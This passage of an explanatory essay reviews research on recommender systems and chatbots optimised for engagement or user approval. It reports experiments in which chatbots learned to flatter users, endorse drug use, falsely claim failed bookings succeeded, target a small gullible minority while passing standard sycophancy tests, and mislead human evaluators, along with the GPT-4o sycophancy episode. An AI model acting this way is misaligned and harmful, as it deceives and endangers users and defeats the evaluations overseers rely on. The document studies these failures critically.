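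A system that optimizes only for the next click will show a user clickbait whenever she trusts the site and news whenever she doesn't, and she will click 55% of the time. A system that always looks at least two steps ahead will show her only news, and she will click 60% of the time. If it could identify the last recommendation, it would switch to clickbait for that one, because losing her trust could no longer reduce later clicks. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

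This example also shows a problem with Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering. The far-sighted system avoids clickbait because it would damage the reader's trust. If recommendations couldn't affect her trust, the same training would favour clickbait. The two policies differ, so under the definition, the system that treats its reader well is exploiting user tampering. The definition covers any system whose influence on people has shaped its policy, whether or not that influence is harmful.

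A longer horizon helps with clickbait because the harm eventually lowers the score. It doesn't help Bob, because he gives high ratings once he has changed. A longer horizon also gives a system time to learn influence that takes many steps. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company that lengthened the horizon to remove clickbait might end up with a system that encourages addiction.

A medium horizon isn't reliably safe either. In one constructed example, leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Changing her loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Changing her scores higher over horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not over shorter or longer ones. No horizon is safe in general, so engineers would need to know which kinds of influence are possible on their own platform and when that influence would lower the score.

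### Short-sighted systems with long-term targets

Engineers may not realise how long their system's horizon is. Carroll and colleagues describe how YouTube, in 2016, chose videos by predicting how long the user would keep watching during the whole session. That watch time depends partly on how the user reacts to later videos, so a video that makes her more receptive to them gets a higher value. This happens even though each choice looks short-sighted, because the system just picks the video with the highest prediction.

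Suppose engineers deploy such a system, record how long people watch, retrain it on the results and repeat. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop amounts to a standard reinforcement learning procedure and converges to the same policy if the predictions are accurate enough. Retraining rewards the system for changing people when it uses a total that includes their later reactions, rather than immediate clicks alone.

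In practice, accurate predictions are hard to get, users and content keep changing, and platforms filter and reorder recommendations before showing them. The target also limits how delayed an effect the system can be rewarded for. If a site ranks videos by watch time for the session, its recommender gets no reward for a change in taste that increases viewing only months later. It could be rewarded for such a change if the site instead ranked videos by whether people were still using it a year later.

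## Do real recommender systems manipulate people in this way?

Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed recommender learned to change its users because doing so raised its score. There is good evidence that large platforms rank content by engagement, some evidence that this favours posts people say they don't want, and some that feeds can shift opinions. But a feed that changed people by accident could produce all of these results, so showing that a system learned to change people requires different evidence.

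### What platforms optimise

Platforms have been fairly open about ranking by engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok's algorithm optimised for retention and time spent, according to an internal document that The New York Times obtained in 2021.

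How far ahead these systems count rewards matters more for manipulation, and it varies widely. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender trained by reinforcement learning. It credited each video with what the user did over the next 4–10 hours, which is too short a period to reward slow changes in taste. Videos that the user didn't click received no reward. One refinement of the method increased viewing time by 0.85%.

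The YouTube system also learned from logs of earlier recommenders, so it credited a video with whatever users did next under those recommenders. This makes it harder for the system to learn a strategy like polarising people and then satisfying them. Polarising people serves the system's objective only if the right videos follow, so a single round of training could find the strategy only if the earlier recommenders were already showing those videos. Repeated retraining could still build up such a strategy gradually.

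Later systems optimise for longer-term outcomes. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes one that maximises a long-term measure of users' satisfaction with what they watch. YouTube launched it on its watch page, then on its home page and Shorts. In one test, the engineers stopped it from counting what users did after ignoring a page of suggestions. The watch page's suggestions then contributed 0.2% more to the satisfaction measure, but the total across YouTube fell by 0.46%. This is a mundane case of a mis-specified objective in production, and the engineers could detect it only because they also measured the total.

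Kuaishou, the Chinese video app, rewards its recommender for bringing people back sooner. In Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, the system tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time between the end of the current session and the start of the next, T₂ is the gap after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is 0.95, so a gap 14 sessions later counts about half as much as the next one. In a live test, people opened the app 0.45% more often than under the previous method. This objective does give a system credit for changes in users that last beyond one sitting.

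A reward that looks immediate can reflect later use. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video platform that rewards viewing time, likes, shares and comments. The platform's engineers chose the weight of each by studying how it related to the time people later spent in the app. *RecoMind* notes that moving to reinforcement learning is costly and risky, which is presumably why many recommenders still just predict the next reaction.

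Companies often describe these goals as satisfaction. Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects satisfaction, and it often will, but the return time is the same whether someone returns to an app every hour because they are satisfied with it or because they are unable to leave it alone.

### Does engagement ranking show people things they don't want?

It did for political posts on Twitter. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based feed would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

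Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much answers varied within the chronological feed.) The engagement feed's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations.

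For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the engagement feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed. The algorithm therefore increased the time people spent on Twitter, but it was only roughly as good as the chronological feed at showing them what they said they wanted, and worse for political tweets.

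Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each participant said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because participants had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards participants' political opponents stayed about the same. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with a larger pool might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

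The algorithm could produce these results without planning, since a system that predicts only the next reply will rank angry tweets highly if they get more replies.

### Do feeds change people?

The largest experiments found no measurable effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Meta and academics replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users used Facebook and Instagram less and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change over three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment in which researchers cut the content people saw from like-minded sources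 by about a third, with no measurable effect on polarisation.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and gave some people politically slanted recommendations. The recommendations had limited effects on people's views about policy.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, that did find effects. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. A browser extension then moved those posts up or down in people's feeds as they browsed, without removing any. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more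 of these posts felt about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about two points warmer.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. But switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed people's party loyalties or feelings about the other party.

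| Experiment | Participants | Length | What the researchers changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Three months | Chronological feed in place of the algorithm | No significant change in political attitudes or polarisation |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook | Three months | A third less content from like-minded sources | No measurable change in polarisation |
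| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 in four experiments | Short-term exposure | Slanted video recommendations | Limited effects on policy views |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | Ten days | Hostile political posts moved up or down | About two points out of 100 in feelings about the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | Seven weeks | Algorithm switched on or off | 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views when switched on, nothing comparable when switched off |

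The difference between switching an algorithm on and switching it off may explain much of the disagreement. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so it still affected what they saw in their chronological feeds. If the same thing happens on Facebook, turning the algorithm off for three months would reveal little about its earlier effects.

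This explanation is plausible, but part of the evidence for it is thin. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, against 8.0% of those who were not switched. The researchers could check this for only 556 people in that group. People who began on the chronological feed were also unusual, because the algorithmic feed was X's default and only 24% of participants were using the chronological one. Many had presumably seen the algorithmic feed before, so the experiment may not have measured the effect of first exposure to it.

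The null result for switching off is harder to attribute to chance, because that part of the experiment had 3,759 people, while the part that found an effect had 1,206.

The experiments also differed in what they changed. Replacing a whole feed alters many things at once, and some of the effects could cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed contained less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Piccardi and colleagues moved only one kind of post, which makes an effect easier to detect but shows less about what the platform's own algorithm does. The outcome measured matters too. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change.

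An average can hide a serious effect on a few people. If a feed moved one user in 50 by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues' estimate of 0.12 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21, so an experiment with that precision would almost certainly miss an effect of 0.02. A seven-week trial would also miss a slow change that added up over several years.

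Another limitation of experiments on individuals is that everyone else stays on the old system. If a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and those posts then also reach users on the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that this could make the long-term effect on content larger than the one they measured. They also accept that the short-term changes in feeling they found may not last.

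### Users and publishers may explain much of the pattern

Sceptics argue that people mostly get what they go looking for. Studies reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that people often reach extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites, although researchers had earlier suspected that recommendations led viewers there step by step. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had automated accounts replay real users' YouTube viewing histories, then had some of the accounts simply follow the recommendations. On average, following the recommendations led to more moderate content than the real users went on to choose, especially for heavy consumers of partisan videos.

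Publishers have their own reasons to chase attention. Lischka and Garz (2023) studied the posts of 37 German news outlets over 54 months, during which Twitter moved from a chronological feed to a ranked one. At least in this case, the increase in clickbait began without ranking, and they found no further increase when ranking arrived.

The sceptics are probably right that the "rabbit hole" story was exaggerated, but their argument is weaker against the results from Twitter and X. Milli and colleagues compared the algorithm's choices with tweets from accounts the same people already followed, so differences in whom people follow can't explain the extra anger. They also asked people what they wanted, and the political tweets the algorithm chose didn't match their answers.

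Users' choices are also hard to separate from the algorithm's influence. Because X's feed affects whom people follow, a study that uses followed accounts as its baseline will attribute some of the algorithm's effect to the user. A study can also mistake users' tastes for the algorithm's effect, since an algorithm learns from what people click and may only be reflecting what they already like.

### Has any recommender learned that changing people pays?

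To show that a recommender manipulates people in this way, researchers would need evidence that changed users are worth more to the platform, and that the recommender would choose differently if it couldn't change them. The experiment on X provides neither. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative, and their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations, but they may have engaged more simply because they liked the posts. The conservative shift could also be a by-product of which posts happened to attract engagement, or of some other aspect of how X ranked posts.

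A live test on YouTube came close to the right comparison. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) compared the existing recommender, which counted only immediate engagement, with one that added up engagement over several days. Both used the same kind of neural network and the same information about users. Over three weeks, the far-sighted version produced sessions with more engagement. The published results cover only engagement, so we can't tell whether the system found videos that people kept enjoying or made people easier to engage.

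The engineers could have tested this without much difficulty. At the end of the three weeks, they could have shown both groups the same unpersonalised selection of videos and compared what each group clicked. A lasting difference between the groups would have meant that the two recommenders had affected people's tastes differently. A survey before and after could have shown whether people welcomed the change.

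The results from Kuaishou are similarly ambiguous. The new system's advantage in app opens grew for about 100 days before it levelled off. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that training was working. Users slowly forming a habit could produce the same curve, and the paper doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

There are reasons to doubt that the Kuaishou system was doing anything elaborate. Other models predict how each user will react to each video, and the system only chooses how much weight to give to eight of those predictions, such as viewing time, likes and comments. It could learn to favour videos that people comment on, but it has little ability to lead someone through a planned sequence of videos on one topic. In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, simulated users returned after 1.96 days on average with a basic version that took future sessions into account,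 compared with 2.00 days with one that ignored them. A gain of only 2% suggests that this version hadn't found a powerful hidden strategy, at least in that simulator.

Another approach is to measure how much influence a platform has, whatever it does with it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a quantity called performative power, the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause by acting differently:

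PP = sup over a in A of (1/|Q|) Σ E‖z₀(q) − z_a(q)‖

Here Q is the group of people or searches being studied, and the sum runs over every member q. A is the set of alternative actions the platform could take, z₀(q) is the current outcome for q, and z_a(q) is the outcome if the platform took action a. Nobody can test every action in A, but the measured effect of any one gives a lower bound on the platform's power.

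*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this for search engines. The researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged results during people's ordinary searches, and collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people over five months. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result lost 42% of its clicks. When the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half. When the extension also added adverts or shopping boxes, the result lost 66%. If a top result normally got clicks from 40% of searches, a 42% loss would put Google's performative power over those clicks at 0.17 or more.

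This is a lot of power over what people click, but only over a single decision. Someone who clicks on the first result because it is first may have the same tastes the next day. For the kind of manipulation in this argument, the outcome z would have to be something like a person's tastes or opinions some weeks later. The experiment on X can be read as measuring such an outcome. It suggests that, for people who had been using the chronological feed, the platform could move political opinions by at least 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. X may have much more influence, because the researchers could only switch people between two existing feeds, and an algorithm designed to change opinions would presumably change them more.

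Even a high value would show only that a platform could change people, so the best evidence about what its system has learned would come from internal records. The far-sighted YouTube system estimated both the chance that someone would click on a video and the engagement that would follow. An auditor with these estimates could look for videos that people were unlikely to enjoy much at the time but that the system scored highly because of the later engagement it predicted. Some would be harmless, such as the first episode of a good series. If others reliably made people more extreme or more dependent on the site, and the system stopped recommending them once engineers removed the credit for later engagement, that would be strong evidence that the system had learned to manipulate people.

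Platforms may already have some of the data needed to study slow changes. In a long-running experiment, Twitter kept a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues (2022) used this group to measure whose tweets the algorithm amplified, and found that it favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries. They didn't measure changes in users' opinions, but a survey of a group like this could show effects that a seven-week trial would miss.

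The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data, which could eventually make such studies possible without relying on companies' goodwill. So far, regulators have concentrated on features that are easier to see. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It cited the highly personalised recommender as well as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, which designers chose. In July 2026, the Commission was still investigating whether the recommender draws people into "rabbit holes".

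## What does a chatbot learn when it is trained on people's approval?

A chatbot trained on people's approval learns to do whatever wins approval. That can mean giving better answers, but in experiments it has also meant flattering people and lying to them. The outcome depends largely on whether raters can recognise a good answer and whether an honest answer can earn a good rating.

### How raters become part of the objective

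In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so paid raters judge a sample. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' judgements, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and how the reward model scores it. Training directly raises only the reward model's score.

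Suppose a share c of a chatbot's answers are correct, and raters approve correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The approval rate is

ct + (1 − c)f

If half of a chatbot's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, its approval rate is 60%. The chatbot can raise this to 70% by getting three-quarters of its answers right. It can also reach 70% without becoming more accurate, if its wrong answers become convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them.

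Companies can also train a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings, which cost nothing to collect. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages and stored history give it more to exploit, because they can reveal what works on her in particular.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

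In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from such reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. They counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

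The conversations covered four kinds of situation, with about 128,000 different openings:

| Setting | What tended to earn high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Encouraging what the user was tempted to do | To endorse drug use, theft and violence, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | To claim success, put the user off booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
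| Advice on actions | The user doing something risky and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea. In another setting, a transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of the drug that stops the body rejecting the organ, and the chatbot suggested taking a break from it. In the booking conversations, the software returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to congratulate them on reservations that didn't exist.

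Before it was trained on ratings, the model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Those few rounds were enough to remove the kind of refusal that Thorstad found somewhat reassuring, in which a chatbot would not go along with a monstrous plan. Some of what the model learned carried over to new situations. For example, a model trained only on advice about risky actions also lied consistently about bookings. Williams and colleagues found similar harm in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

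This kind of manipulation can work over a shorter horizon than a recommender needs to benefit from changing someone's tastes. Each conversation lasted one or two turns, and the chatbot gained by exploiting weaknesses that people already had. For this reason, Williams and colleagues call it feedback gaming rather than tampering. They also tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly.

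### Finding the 2% who can be manipulated

In those therapy conversations, every user rewarded encouragement. Real people who want to stop drinking or gambling often prefer to hear the truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with two kinds of users. Some gave gameable feedback, meaning that a chatbot could win good ratings from them by harmful or dishonest means, while the others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot also saw notes from earlier conversations, which described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent.

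Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving approval, the chatbot learned to identify and harm them while behaving well with everyone else. The researchers gave it the same message twice, with different notes about the sender, a man called Mateo who had shouted at his sous-chef and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it called his staff and family "weak and incompetent" and told him his wife should be more submissive.

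The word "gullible" makes gameable users easy to identify, so the researchers also tested other clues. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned this distinction faster than the one based on "gullible". In another version, the two groups opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart from their next reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

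But half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, which makes targeting much easier. Suppose a gameable user rates a harmful reply 9 and a proper one 4, while anyone else rates them 2 and 8. A chatbot that maximises its average rating would give the harmful reply only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. A weak clue is enough if half of all users are gameable, but if only 2% are, the clue has to be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The notes in the 2% experiment were that informative. A real chatbot might get equally strong evidence from months of conversation, but the experiments with subtle clues don't establish that it could find a rare group.

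### Why filters and safety training didn't solve it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples from existing safety datasets into each round of training. This had little effect, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data.

The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read the highly rated conversations and reject the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was reliable or clearly better than the others.

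In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about reservations, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After training with the filter, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. It never mentioned that the booking system had failed. The filter, GPT-4o-mini, let many of these conversations through even though the researchers had explicitly told it that hiding such errors was deceptive.

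The filter was better at spotting harm in the therapy and political conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful there. It had learned from borderline replies that the filter let through. When the slightly more encouraging of two acceptable replies is repeatedly preferred, training probably pushes the model towards encouragement in general, and the model goes further than any example it saw. A filter that removes only clearly harmful conversations doesn't remove that pressure.

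### What the standard tests missed

A developer might hope to catch such a model with tests before release. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. The other measures whether a model is kinder about a poem, an argument or a maths solution when the user claims to like it or to have written it. A third test measures how often a model completes sentences with toxic language. Williams and colleagues report these scores, where higher is worse:

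| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

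The tests picked up something in the models trained on politics and on therapy conversations with only gameable users. But they missed the model that targeted 2% of users, and the model that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as the original. The safety data made matters worse in one respect, because it halved the first sycophancy score and cut toxicity by two-thirds while the chatbot kept encouraging people's worst impulses in therapy conversations.

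One would expect this from targeting, because the test questions don't come from anyone the model has learned to exploit. A tester could add notes about a gullible user to every question, but nobody would think to add that the user likes red. The developer could have another model check conversations from the training data, which worked for the blatant cases, but outside testers usually don't have that data.

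### Reasoning that comes to justify the reward

Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained on therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost never stopped it from giving harmful advice. It justified whatever training had rewarded, usually by appealing to the user's own good. In one case, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take some to get through his shifts. The model wrote that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then planned to leave out the drug's dangers. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of arguing for what one already wants to do. They had never trained the model on written reasoning, so training on its replies must have distorted its reasoning too.

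Written reasoning is weak evidence of intent, since it may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The prompt was also unusually insistent, telling the model to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached the root of its motivation. The two versions of Mateo are better evidence, because the chatbot changed its tactic to suit the person, as the behavioural test of intent requires. But the experiment with favourite colours suggests that it could do this by learning to associate a clue with a reply, without anything resembling a plan.

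### Can simulated users show what real ones would teach?

Williams and colleagues decided what their simulated users would reward, which is an obvious objection to their experiments. They instructed the users to like encouragement, set up a booking system that kept failing, and made risky actions turn out well. They concede that parts of this are unrealistic, but argue that the problem could arise even if only a small minority of real users gave such feedback, because the model can learn to target those users. They also say that repeatedly deploying such a model on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical.

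The reply is reasonable but limited. Few people would deny that some users like having bad decisions endorsed, or that anyone might thank a chatbot for a booking before finding out that it doesn't exist. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot will learn to exploit these weaknesses if the ratings reward it, but it doesn't measure how often real ratings do. In most of the experiment's conversations, an honest reply also had little chance of a good rating. Real booking systems usually work, and when they do, users prefer the honest reply.

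Williams and colleagues also point to Wen and colleagues' experiment, which used real people, as support for their own.

### Real evaluators and a disputed result

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's answers more accurate or only more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge 250 answers from each model before training and 250 after. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

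For the stories, the researchers tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators themselves tended to write a couple of simple tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval rose:

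| Task | Rise in approval | Judgements that were mistaken | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators chose between two answers for each story, so their result in the first case was worse than a coin toss. For the programs, if about a third were correct throughout, then by the approval formula the rise in approvals of wrong programs would account for about 12 of the 14.3 points gained.

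After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness doesn't explain the result. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than chance here, although it had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

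*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) shows that this evidence is weaker than it first appeared. The original training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was not given the story. The model therefore had almost no way to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not penalise wrong answers. When Chandna and colleagues ran that code, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

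They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, step-by-step reasoning and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support that. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning must have made some difference too.

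According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defend the missing information as realistic because busy raters can't check long documents. This defense has some merit, but the original paper didn't mention it, and its own evaluators did have the story. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also didn't retrain the programming model, where the cuts were less severe and affected roughly a third of the problems, so the programming result is less in doubt than the story results.

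The evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so the study still shows that a model can learn to mislead people when neither it nor the reward model can tell what is true. It no longer shows that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect, because the model mostly earned approval by being right once it could. More capable models can be right more often, which should make them less likely to learn to mislead people on easy questions, but they will also get questions that are harder for raters to check. Chandna and colleagues still accept the broader danger, and say that training on users' feedback has already caused such behaviour in deployed products, as the GPT-4o update suggests.

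### Competing for sales, votes and attention

A chatbot in a market can win approval honestly, but it also has to beat a rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who each chose between two versions of a message. The researchers then trained the models to imitate the winning versions. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the results for harmful content. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

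With the second method, the results were:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm measured | Share of messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% → 6.41% |
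| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% → 5.53% |

After training, both models also used more populist rhetoric and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. The exception was that Llama spread less disinformation on social media.

The paper's headline figures make the effect sound larger than it was. The 188.6% rise in disinformation was an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, though this is still the most worrying result in the paper. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. In the version with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. The election figures also combine results from different models, pairing Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises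 in disinformation and populism.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from competition. Qwen's largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57.1%, came with almost no gain in sales. If the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 15, which could be chance. Retraining a model on its own writing might also make it careless with facts, regardless of which versions the researchers selected. In one example, a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78, which looks more like rounding than a bid for attention. Comparing these models with ones trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effects of competition from those of retraining.

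El and Zou tested one result on real people. Participants compared pairs of pitches and preferred those from the trained Llama in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. But training added only about one misleading pitch in every 300. Even if each of these had turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain only about 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points that Llama gained with the simulated audience. The rest came from better honest pitches or from kinds of persuasion that GPT-4o didn't count as misrepresentation, which might include vague praise such as "high-quality materials".

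## Have deployed chatbots manipulated users, and how far can they move people?

Researchers have found deployed chatbots using guilt, pleading and flattery on their users, and at least two companies have described rewarding chatbots for users' reactions. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest public case linking this behaviour to such a reward, because OpenAI traced the model's flattery partly to one. In most other cases, the behaviour could also come from a designer's instruction or from the human text the model learned to imitate.

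### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The updated model did more than pay compliments. OpenAI says it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The company trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. It believes that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes in the update, weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the existing reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for a quarter of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.25 to 6.75. If they count for two-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8. Changing the weight given to each signal can therefore change the model's behaviour,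 even if what each signal rewards stays the same.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. The company's account includes no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up signal, so it doesn't show how much that signal mattered. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of the chatbot changes over time.

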